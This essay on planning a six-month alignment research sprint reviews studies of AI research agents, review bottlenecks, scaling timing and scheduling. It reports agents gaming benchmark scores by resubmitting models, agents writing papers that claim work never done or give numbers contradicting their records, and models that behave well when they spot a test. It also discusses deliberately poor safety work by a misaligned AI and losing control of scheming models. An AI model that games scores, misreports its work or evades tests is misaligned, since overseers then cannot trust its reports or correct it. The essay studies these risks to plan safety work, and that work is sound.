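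Better judgment in choosing questions, designing experiments and deciding whether to continue or stop reduces the number of experiments a team runs. This also saves computing and review time. A team that finds a fix in eight rounds instead of twelve saves a third of the calendar time, whatever each round involves.

The imaginary AutomatedCorp had all of these advantages at once. Real agents in 2026 are numerous and fast, but their judgment is much weaker.

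### Alignment failures that a benchmark can measure

The best evidence that agents can do useful alignment research comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of the ten failures it covers, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the score to a forum the other agents could read.

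For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The experiment therefore shows that many quick attempts with feedback can beat one careful attempt without it, but not that the agents had better ideas. The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour per agent compared with $150 for each person.

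The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. If this holds more widely, senior alignment researchers do not need to suggest methods for problems of this kind and can spend their time on other work.

Another test was closer to what a company would do in a sprint. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, taken before most of its alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% in automated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The two versions may differ more in respects that the audits didn't cover.

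These tasks suit agents unusually well. Each attempt took half an hour of training, and a computer could score the result. Five agents sharing 150 attempts would each run about 30 rounds. If every round needed two days of training, 30 rounds would take 60 days, a third of a six-month sprint, no matter how fast the agents worked. The researchers expect these long training times to slow progress on failures that appear only when a model works on a task for days.

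The scores also depended on people, who had chosen three to five benchmarks for each failure and checked that they worked. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring caught these attempts, and none became a reported method.

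### Research questions without a score

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

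The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the human researchers', then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

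Other AI systems had reviewed the drafts dozens of times and pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. More AI review would have done little to save these projects, because the agents used the criticism they already had poorly. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. Two questions are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models.

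*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included some of those newer models. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received these conditions in advance and, with no time limit, took about 14 hours per paper on average. None of their 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

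GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. Astra's lead is a little uncertain, because the automated judge was also GPT-6 Astra and may have been lenient towards its own work. The standard was also strict, since a single failed item failed the whole paper. The research problems came from physics, chemistry and related fields, so the exact rates may not apply to alignment. But if anything like 84% of agents' reports were unreliable in a sprint, the reports would take a lot of effort to use, even though agents could produce them quickly.

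Human direction can help a great deal when the agents' task is to invent a test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta had an agent running on the company's Muse Spark model build benchmarks for research agents. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to be of much use, with Muse Spark itself scoring 90 out of 100. The score was 84 when a person described the aim of a benchmark in one sentence, and 44 with a detailed specification and a selection of sources. On another topic the effect was smaller. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98 on the one made without direction, 91 on the one with a one-sentence aim and 84 on the one with detailed instructions.

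These comparisons rest on very few runs, and the agent without direction also picked its own topic. Even so, they help explain why human ideas added nothing in Anthropic's experiment, where people had already made the most important judgments by choosing what to measure. A company with a few senior researchers and thousands of agents should probably have the seniors specify tests in detail and let the agents look for methods that pass them.

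### Agents in daily use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. They mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

AI systems could save experts time in a sprint by answering some of the newcomers' questions. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were not working. Attendance fell in 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding them. If agents could answer half the questions that newcomers would otherwise ask an expert, each newcomer might take up an eighth of an expert's time instead of the quarter assumed in the earlier example.

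Agents' success rate rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgments, and only for tasks whose outcome it could determine, so the share is approximate. Interventions also use up some of the time that round-the-clock work should save. If an agent gets stuck at seven in the evening and nobody looks at it until nine the next morning, the project loses 14 hours.

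The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown, so the agents may not be the only cause. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

### Shared findings and shared biases

Agents that work on the same problem can build on each other's results, but they can also copy each other's mistakes. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. The agents worked independently in one setup, shared their findings in a second, and both shared findings and took specialized roles in a third. Across four kernels and two OpenAI models, every setup produced a working kernel in seven of the eight combinations.

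Sharing alone produced faster kernels than independent work in five of these seven cases, but slower ones in the other two, by 13% and 31%. Sharing combined with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven, and its running times were 2 to 28% shorter than those from independent agents. In the full system, a leader agent chose the roles and decided which findings to pass on. It could send a supported solution to every agent that might need it, but an unsolved problem to only one more agent, so that the whole team would not work on the same uncertain diagnosis.

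Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs and did not give the setups equal computing power. The task is also favorable, because an agent can measure a kernel's speed exactly and within moments. In alignment, an agent often cannot tell so quickly whether a colleague's finding is true, so passing the finding on is riskier.

In the same work, switching to a better model helped far more than using a team of agents. On seven kernels, OpenAI's standard Codex agent achieved an average speedup of 1.7 times with the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a team of agents with the same model achieved 2.3 times. Codex with GPT-6 Astra achieved 6.3 times. A company in a sprint therefore has a strong reason to use its best model for research, if it can do so safely.

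Adding copies of a model, even an excellent one, does not add new points of view. Trammell argues that copies of one model share its biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. Developers could eventually train copies to differ from each other more than people do, but he considers their similarity a severe limitation for now.

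The agents in Anthropic's experiment tended to use similar methods. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on an earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% used another well-known technique. The scores kept rising anyway, but hundreds of similar attempts offer little protection if the shared technique has a flaw that the benchmarks miss.

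The researchers also ran agents that could test a method only if an AI judge found it novel enough. These agents produced more unusual methods and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the unusual method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy. A company can therefore get some variety this way, but it still has to find out which of the unusual methods are good.

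Shared biases are most dangerous when copies review each other's work. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of serious errors. If five such reviewers made their mistakes independently, all five would miss a given serious error only about 0.03% of the time. But if no copy of the model can see 15% of serious errors, five copies will miss at least that 15%, and adding more copies won't help. A person or a model from another developer may catch some of those errors, but a company that keeps its sprint secret may be unwilling to show its results to a competitor's model.

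### A 14-day research cycle

The steps that agents don't speed up limit how much time they can save. In a hypothetical 14-day research cycle, labor such as designing an experiment, writing code and analyzing the results takes eight days. Computing takes four, and a senior researcher spends the last two reviewing the result and deciding what to do next. If agents cut the labor to one day and change nothing else, the cycle takes 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 days, so an eightfold speedup of the labor makes the research only twice as fast.

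| Situation | Labor, days | Computing, days | Human review, days | Whole cycle, days | Full cycles in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the labor | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 13 |
| Agents do the labor | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 26 |
| Agents need no time at all | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Agents do the labor, and review takes half as long | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Agents do the labor, and computing takes half as long | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 36 |
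| Agents do the labor, and produce so much that review takes longer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 18 |

Once agents do the labor, making them infinitely fast saves one day per cycle, the same as cutting the review from two days to one. If the agents produce far more reports than people did and the review grows to five days, most of the gain disappears. Senior researchers could avoid that delay only by checking less, as did the code reviewers studied by He and colleagues, who approved more changes without comment.

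The table also assumes that the project needs the same number of cycles whether people or agents do the labor. A project of 12 cycles takes 168 days with people and 84 with agents. If agents also chose the experiments, and their poor choices raised the number of cycles to 24, the project would again take 168 days. The results of Kirgis and colleagues make this a realistic danger with open-ended questions. A company can largely avoid it by having people continue to choose the experiments during the two days of review.

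### Why people still have to check the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the obstacles to automating this review in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Developers need to recognize good work both to train an AI to do it and to know when they can trust the AI. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty depends on how people can check the research.

Some work can be judged by a single number, such as a benchmark score. Most empirical science has no such number, but an interpretation of one experiment usually predicts the results of others, so researchers can test it. Carlsmith counts a large part of alignment research as empirical work of this kind and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual research is harder to check, for example working out how an AI might come to deceive its developers, or whether an argument that a model is safe holds. Often no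 experiment can settle such a question before people have to act on the answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and politics suggest that this is a slow way to reach agreement. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which makes it hard to say when an AI has reached the level of the best experts.

A misaligned AI might also do poor safety work on purpose, which would make all of these checks less reliable.

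Even without that danger, mistakes by AI researchers may be harder to notice than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Some of the remaining mistakes will also be unfamiliar. An agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file with a name like "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

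The hardest task is to judge all the evidence together. Ten papers may all wrongly conclude that a model has no hidden goals if they rely on the same theory of how models behave. A reviewer who reads them one by one may find no error in any. The agents' shared training makes such shared assumptions more likely, and some will be hard to see.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap recommends that, by default, the company stop scaling when its models could take over AI research and safety work if they were trustworthy. They expect smarter models to add little at that point. The company would have to hold the models back until people understood their results well enough to know they were correct, so human understanding would limit how fast the work could go. If the models' abilities turned out to be the limit instead, Greenblatt and Larsen would recommend scaling further, provided the company could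 still control smarter models.

The example above partly supports this. In a seven-day cycle, faster agents can save at most one more day. But smarter agents might choose better experiments, so that people have to understand the results of eight cycles instead of twelve. They might also find simpler solutions or explain them more clearly. Today's agents have not reached the level the roadmap describes, and their failures on open-ended questions suggest that better judgment would still help a great deal.

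### Reducing the time that review takes

Giving agents tasks with measurable outcomes is the most reliable way to save review time. In Anthropic's experiment, a separate program scored every model, kept the test questions hidden from the agents and disqualified methods that clearly made a model worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions. People could then focus on whether the benchmarks measured the right thing, instead of reading 150 proposals.

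AI systems can also do part of the review. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the automated judge took less than half an hour per paper on average and checked, among other things, whether the numbers in the paper matched the agent's own records. A company could run this check on every report and send senior researchers only the reports that pass. At the failure rate in that test, they would receive 21 papers instead of 135.

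Other kinds of error are harder for an AI reviewer to find. Li and colleagues found that current research agents are not yet good enough at locating reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Some proposals would split a difficult judgment into smaller questions that people can answer with AI help. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, some of these questions will still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are related.

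The paper suggests a different approach that would leave reviewers with far less to read. Agents would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and other agents would try to predict the original conclusions from these results alone. The better the predictions, the less the condensed version has left out. But conclusions that were wrong in the original research would still be wrong in the condensed version.

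Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve methods for checking conceptual research. For example, agents could run large numbers of experiments on how well people judge difficult claims with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researchers, which is close to the goal of a Plan C sprint, will need mainly empirical work. He adds that companies have commercial reasons to solve many of the same checking problems, because they also want AI to do capabilities research and other science. In a six-month sprint, the better methods would have to be ready early enough for the company to use them.

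Carlsmith also points out that research can continue while people check it, as long as they can step in when they find a problem. In the 14-day example, agents could start the next cycle as soon as the computing ends, so each cycle would take five days instead of seven. Suppose one review in five finds an error that forces the agents to restart the current cycle. They lose the two days of work done since the review began, which adds 0.4 days to the average cycle. At 5.4 days per cycle, the company completes 33 cycles instead of 26 in 26 weeks. Even if every review found such an error, the research would be no slower than if the agents had waited, although it would waste computing power.

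AI systems can continue their work before people review it only where the company can undo a mistake. The company can discard a bad experiment two days later, but it may not be able to take back control from a misaligned model that it has already trusted to continue the research. People have to finish reviewing the model before that handoff, however long it takes.

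## Preparing and scheduling a six-month sprint

The review before a handoff has to come at the end of a sprint, but a company can finish much of the other work before the sprint begins. Work done while the company is still scaling doesn't use up any of its lead.

### Work to finish in advance

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, advises an imaginary responsible developer to spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI substantially speeds up AI research. Clymer's three priorities are making the risks known outside the company, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and preparing very strong security. Security also protects the sprint, because a rival that steals the leader's model catches up at once.

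Tests probably take the most preparation. Greenblatt and Larsen expect building test models and evaluations to be a substantial part of the difficulty of their plan, and possibly most of it. Some tests can't be made quickly. For example, researchers could test whether an AI can do conceptual research by asking it to rediscover unpublished results, but only if somebody has kept those results out of the training data. They could also check whether a model trained on a limited body of text comes up with ideas that people had later, but the company would have to train that model first.

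The company should also decide beforehand which tests to reserve for the final validation. In a sprint, hundreds of people will be trying to raise scores, and once they have all worked to improve the model's score on a test, that score is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Engineers can build interpretability tools on the current model, although they will probably have to adapt them to the model studied in the sprint. Building the tools early still saves weeks of writing and debugging.

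Stopping a large training run frees its machines immediately, but other parts of the company will want them. For example, one version of a pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would give all computing power to customers. A company that wants to use the machines for alignment should settle this in advance, and set up the permissions and secure systems that several hundred new users will need.

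The company can also agree on success criteria more easily before the sprint. The roadmap assumes that the company's leaders lean towards pressing ahead, and they will lean that way most strongly in the last weeks, with a rival close behind. The company can write down early which results would allow a handoff, which would extend the sprint, and who decides.

### From 2% to 50%

In an online discussion of what an AI company should do about a possible pause, one participant proposed that the company devote more than 10% of its effort to safety as a pause approaches, with active planning every day. During the pause, more than half of both its computing power and its capabilities researchers would go to safety. The participant argued that going straight from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and waste a lot of effort.

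The earlier assumption that each newcomer takes up a quarter of an expert's time shows why. If 2% of a company's 1,000 researchers work on alignment, it has 20 experts, but moving another 480 people to alignment would require 120 teachers. If the company has already expanded the group to 100, the remaining 400 newcomers need 100 teachers, so it has just enough if every expert teaches full-time at first.

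Another participant doubted that a company built for scaling is a good place for safety research, because its staff are used to pushing ahead and could become very rich by doing so. This participant thought the company should concentrate on keeping the pause going and many of its researchers should move to other organizations. Others replied that these researchers have the most relevant skills and a few months' head start in working with the most capable models. The reply is more convincing for a six-month sprint, because new organizations would use up much of that time getting started. The concern about incentives is still a reason to ask capabilities researchers beforehand whether they would really change their work, since some might leave for a competitor or continue their old research under a new name.

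### Whether early human research adds or multiplies

If AI systems will do most of the alignment research during a sprint, human research done before it might hardly matter. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views of this. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter whether people or AI systems do it. On the multiplicative view, people increasingly direct and judge AI systems' work, so they get more out of each AI researcher when they understand the subject better.

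Suppose people do 10 units of research before a sprint in which AI systems do 1,000. On the additive view, the total is 1,010 units, and the early work contributes about 1% of it. If the early work instead improves people's understanding enough to make the AI research 10% more productive, it contributes 100 units, ten times as much. The post suggests a similar factor of ten for the value of what people learn now.

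Both views fit some of the evidence. When Anthropic's agents worked on failures that a benchmark could measure, starting from a human idea made no difference, which fits the additive view better. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave open-ended questions had plenty of time and money left but lacked judgment, and a person who knew the subject could have redirected them. One reader of the post says language models are useful to him only on subjects he almost knows already, because he can't spot a wrong answer on other subjects.

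Another reader objects that the shortage of expert supervisors will be brief. He expects companies to have trouble using their most capable models safely, so he would work first on oversight, including monitoring and debate, which would help with everyone's research problems at once. The post's author answers that nobody can measure whether better oversight has kept the chance of a catastrophe the same while the model became more powerful. The reader suggests asking instead whether the safety team is equally worried by both plans. A company can do that, but the answer is only as good as the team's judgment, which people should be improving according to the multiplicative view.

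The critic also sorts the work to do before AI speeds up research into three kinds:

- problems that people must solve before they can use AI researchers safely and productively, such as oversight
- problems that AI will not speed up much, such as very conceptual research and policy
- problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones that AI can speed up

A company preparing a sprint can leave the search for training methods against an existing benchmark until later, because agents can do this quickly. Conceptual work has to start early, as Soares's argument about serial research also implies.

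### When to stop scaling

Starting later gives the company more capable AIs to do the research. In the roadmap, AI first makes the labor in AI research three times as fast, and later, when it can write code better than any person, fifteen times as fast. Between those points, safety research is expected to go about three times as fast as it would without AI. One of the estimates behind this figure raises the speedup of AI research to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety research speedup of about 2 at the beginning of the period and 5 at the end.

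The number of research cycles rises by much less. In the 14-day cycle described earlier, labor took eight days, computing four and human review two. If AI makes the labor twice as fast, the cycle takes 10 days, and 18 cycles fit in six months. If it makes the labor five times as fast, the cycle takes 7.6 days, and almost 24 fit. The later sprint therefore has 2.5 times the labor speedup but only about a third more cycles.

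A later start also gives researchers a more relevant model to study. In the same online discussion, someone supposed that a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. A method developed two generations too early would then have a 56% chance of still working. Another participant thought the purpose of a pause is to find principles that hold for much more capable AI, and that methods that must be rechecked with each generation don't serve it. Six months is probably too short to find such principles, so this disagreement matters more for a pause of several years.

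The argument for starting earlier is that the company gets more cycles before its models become dangerous, and can use what it learns in every later training run. The weaker models available then are also less able to deceive the people studying them. But an early sprint uses up as much of the company's lead as a late one. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for five will have almost no lead left when its models become capable enough to take over the research.

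Greenblatt and Larsen's default is therefore to wait until that point, but they would stop earlier in three situations:

- The company may lose control of its models before that point, because the measures that limit what an untrustworthy model can do stop working. They would still accept some of this risk to have more time later.
- The company has such a large lead that it can afford an early pause as well as a late one, which is unlikely under Plan C.
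- Security is poor and China advances mainly with stolen American models and methods. Slowing down then costs almost nothing, because China slows down too.

They would scale beyond that point if the models' own abilities limited the research, or if the company was confident that it had a method to keep even smarter models from scheming against it. A small safety team that cannot stop its company from scaling might also have to wait for more capable models that can do the research quickly enough.

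The date of the default starting point is hard to predict. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would be speeding up AI research at that point is 5-fold to 100-fold. A company should therefore have its tests and plans ready well before it expects to need them, and count the weeks of the sprint from the day it stops scaling.

### A model in which safety knowledge builds up over time

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models some of these considerations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and a company puts 50% of it into capabilities research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers.

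The hazard is the rate per month at which people lose control of AI. One part of it comes from having a capable model in use, and continues during a pause. The other comes from training a more capable one, and stops during a pause. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both parts:

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

With 5% of computing power in safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month. After a year it has grown by 1.03, so the hazard at every later stage is only 36% of what it would have been. If the company puts a share s of its computing power into safety, S grows faster by a factor of

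½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)

If the company stops capabilities research and gives those machines to safety, safety's share of computing power, s, rises from 5% to 55%. Safety then has eleven times the computing power but learns only 2.2 times as fast. This is another rule for estimating how much time parallel effort saves, and with the assumed numbers it falls at the cautious end of the rules in earlier sections.

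Gan takes the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the probability of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5% for safety, would give the same 40%. The other three figures in the table are calculated from his formulas, on the assumption that development resumes along its old path after the pause.

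| Pause | Computing power for safety during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% |
| 6 months at the start | 5% | 57% |
| 12 months at the start | 5% | 40% |
| 6 months at the start | 55% | 37% |
| 6 months, halfway to the final capability level | 55% | 59% |

In this model, redirecting the machines makes six months worth slightly more than twelve. The timing of the pause matters just as much. Capability reaches its halfway point after 15 of the 18 months. By then, the company has already gone through a quarter of the total hazard, and its models are more dangerous to keep in use during the pause.

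The result favors an early start partly because the model assumes safety research is equally productive throughout. For the later pause to do as well as the early one, research during it would have to be about 3.2 times as productive as research during the early one. By the halfway point, AI has made capabilities research about 3.2 times as fast for the same computing power. If safety research gains less, as the roadmap's exponent of 0.6 implies, it is only about twice as fast, and the early pause is still better. The model also assumes that everything learned on an early AI model applies fully to later ones. If a quarter of it were lost with each generation, the later pause could be better.

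The paper mainly studies racing, and its results are discouraging for a company that sprints alone. In Gan's model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. A company accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, which at full speed would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Under a rule for all three, a reduction 1/33 as large would justify the same delay. If one company cuts its capabilities research to almost nothing, the other two slow down somewhat and the probability falls to 57%. If all three do so, it falls to 6%, but development takes 69 months.

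Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how a company could keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of roughly 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it has to halve almost six times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so a six-month sprint achieves about two.

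The rest has to come afterwards, and growing computing power makes that easier. After a year's delay the company has four times as many machines, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety. The version of this plan in which customers give up least begins with 7.5 months of only safety research. A third paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), discusses putting more of the safety effort early in the period, when machines are fewer and models weaker, so customers presumably give up less.

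These numbers are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and the AI Futures Project's probabilities are judgments. The model also makes safety research depend on its share of computing power but not on the total, which leaves out one of the main reasons for waiting. A planner can use the equations to see which assumptions would have to change for a later start to be better, but should not use them to choose a date.

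### A 26-week schedule

Once the company has stopped scaling, the number of research cycles depends on how it divides the sprint's 26 weeks. Suppose ramp-up takes four weeks, final validation takes another four, and each cycle between them takes two. The sprint then has room for (26 − 4 − 4) / 2 = 9 cycles.

| Change to the plan | Cycles |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Turnaround of one week instead of two | 18 |
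| Four more weeks before a competitor catches up | 11 |
| No ramp-up, because staff trained beforehand | 11 |
| Twice the staff | 9, with more experiments in each |
| No ramp-up and a turnaround of one week | 22 |

With twice the staff and a parallelization exponent of 0.7, the company would make about 1.6 times as much progress in each cycle. It would still have only nine chances to look at results and change direction.

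Small savings in turnaround add up because they recur in every cycle. Cutting each cycle from 14 days to about 11.5 gives the company 11 cycles, as many as it would get with four more weeks of lead. A planner can probably cut two and a half days from each cycle more easily than a government can delay a competitor by a month.

Halving the cycle is harder. Suppose its 14 days consist of three days of preparation, two of waiting for machines, five of training, one of evaluation and three of waiting for a review. If the company eliminates all the waiting, the cycle still takes nine days. To get down to seven, the company has to prepare experiments faster or train smaller models.

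The schedule also assumes that every experiment fits in two weeks. If the company has to retrain its large model once, and this takes six weeks as in the earlier plan, that run replaces three cycles. The researchers then have six other cycles to work out what the run should contain.

### A failed validation in week 24

Suppose that in week 24, halfway through the final validation, researchers discover that training the model not to think about ways of deceiving people has also left it unable to ask users sensible questions when an instruction is unclear. This example comes from *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list Soares wrote in July 2017 of discoveries that would make a team redesign or retrain large parts of a system. The list also includes alarms that stop working because the system's internal representations keep changing, and parts of a system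 that fall out of balance when it becomes more capable.

Soares warns that the list is one person's first thoughts on one day and not a representative sample. He expects the real difficulty to come earlier and be more embarrassing. Researchers might see in a model's internal activity that it has the goal of harming people, and have no idea how to change it. The list predates today's language models, but its general point still applies to a schedule, because researchers must fix faults as well as find them, and many of the repairs he describes take months. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a careful developer would need a lead of more than a year.

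In week 24, the company has two weeks left, enough for one more cycle but not for another validation. Validating the repaired version would take until week 30 if one cycle fixes the fault, or week 34 if the repair needs three. The company could take the extra weeks from the part of its lead it had reserved for after the handoff. It could also give up its lead, continue the research and offer the findings to whoever overtakes it, but Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders are very unlikely to accept that.

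The worst choice would be to patch the model until the tests pass. Soares points out that removing a symptom is usually much easier than removing its cause. If researchers keep removing symptoms, they eventually stop getting warnings even though the model is still unsafe.

Validating earlier would leave more time to respond to a fault. Suppose the company starts its first full validation after five cycles, in week 14, and finds the same fault in week 16. It then has ten weeks left, enough for three more cycles and a complete second validation.

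| | One validation at the end | First validation after five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Total cycles in 26 weeks | 9 | 8 |
| Fault found | week 24 | week 16 |
| Cycles left for a repair before the last validation | 0 | 3 |

The second plan gives up only one cycle. Its first version is less mature and more likely to fail, and some faults may appear only in the final version. If the first validation takes the full four weeks to reveal a fault, the company has two cycles left to repair it instead of three. Even so, the second plan is probably better for any company that doesn't expect to succeed on the first attempt.

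With extra staff and machines, the company could further protect the schedule by preparing two versions of the model that rely on different methods and validating both at the end. If each had a 40% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 16%. This lowers the risk of a delay in week 24, when extra effort could no longer make up the lost time.

### Signs of which resource is short

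During the sprint, a planner has to find out what is holding up the work before deciding what to add.

| Sign | What is probably short | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Machines stand idle while researchers are still preparing experiments | People who can prepare them | Have AI agents write code and produce data, and move engineers from projects with spare weeks |
| Experiments wait in line for machines | Computing power | Run experiments on the critical path first, stop weak runs early and use smaller models |
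| Finished reports wait for an answer | Senior researchers' time | Run fewer projects, standardize reports and ask narrower questions |
| Several teams come up with the same result | Different ideas, or communication between teams | Keep a shared record of experiments and have one team try another assumption |
| Many teams wait for the same experiment | Serial time | Give that experiment the best machines and engineers, and prepare next steps for each likely result |

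The signs can mislead. Some machines may be idle on purpose, and two teams may run the same important experiment to check the result. Quick answers may come from overloaded reviewers who no longer read closely.

The worst mistake is to hire more people when teams are waiting for one experiment. If a retraining run has four weeks to go, newcomers cannot speed it up, and they take time from the people who will interpret its results. The waiting teams could write validation tests or look for ways the result might be wrong.

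Removing one limit usually exposes another. In the 14-day cycle above, teams wait three days for reviews and two for machines. If the company eliminates the wait for reviews, teams will submit new experiments sooner, and the wait for machines may grow from two days to four. The cycle would then take 13 days instead of the expected 11. A planner should check the signs at least once per cycle. If nobody notices for two cycles that every team is waiting for the same overloaded reviewer, the company may have wasted two of its nine chances to learn something.
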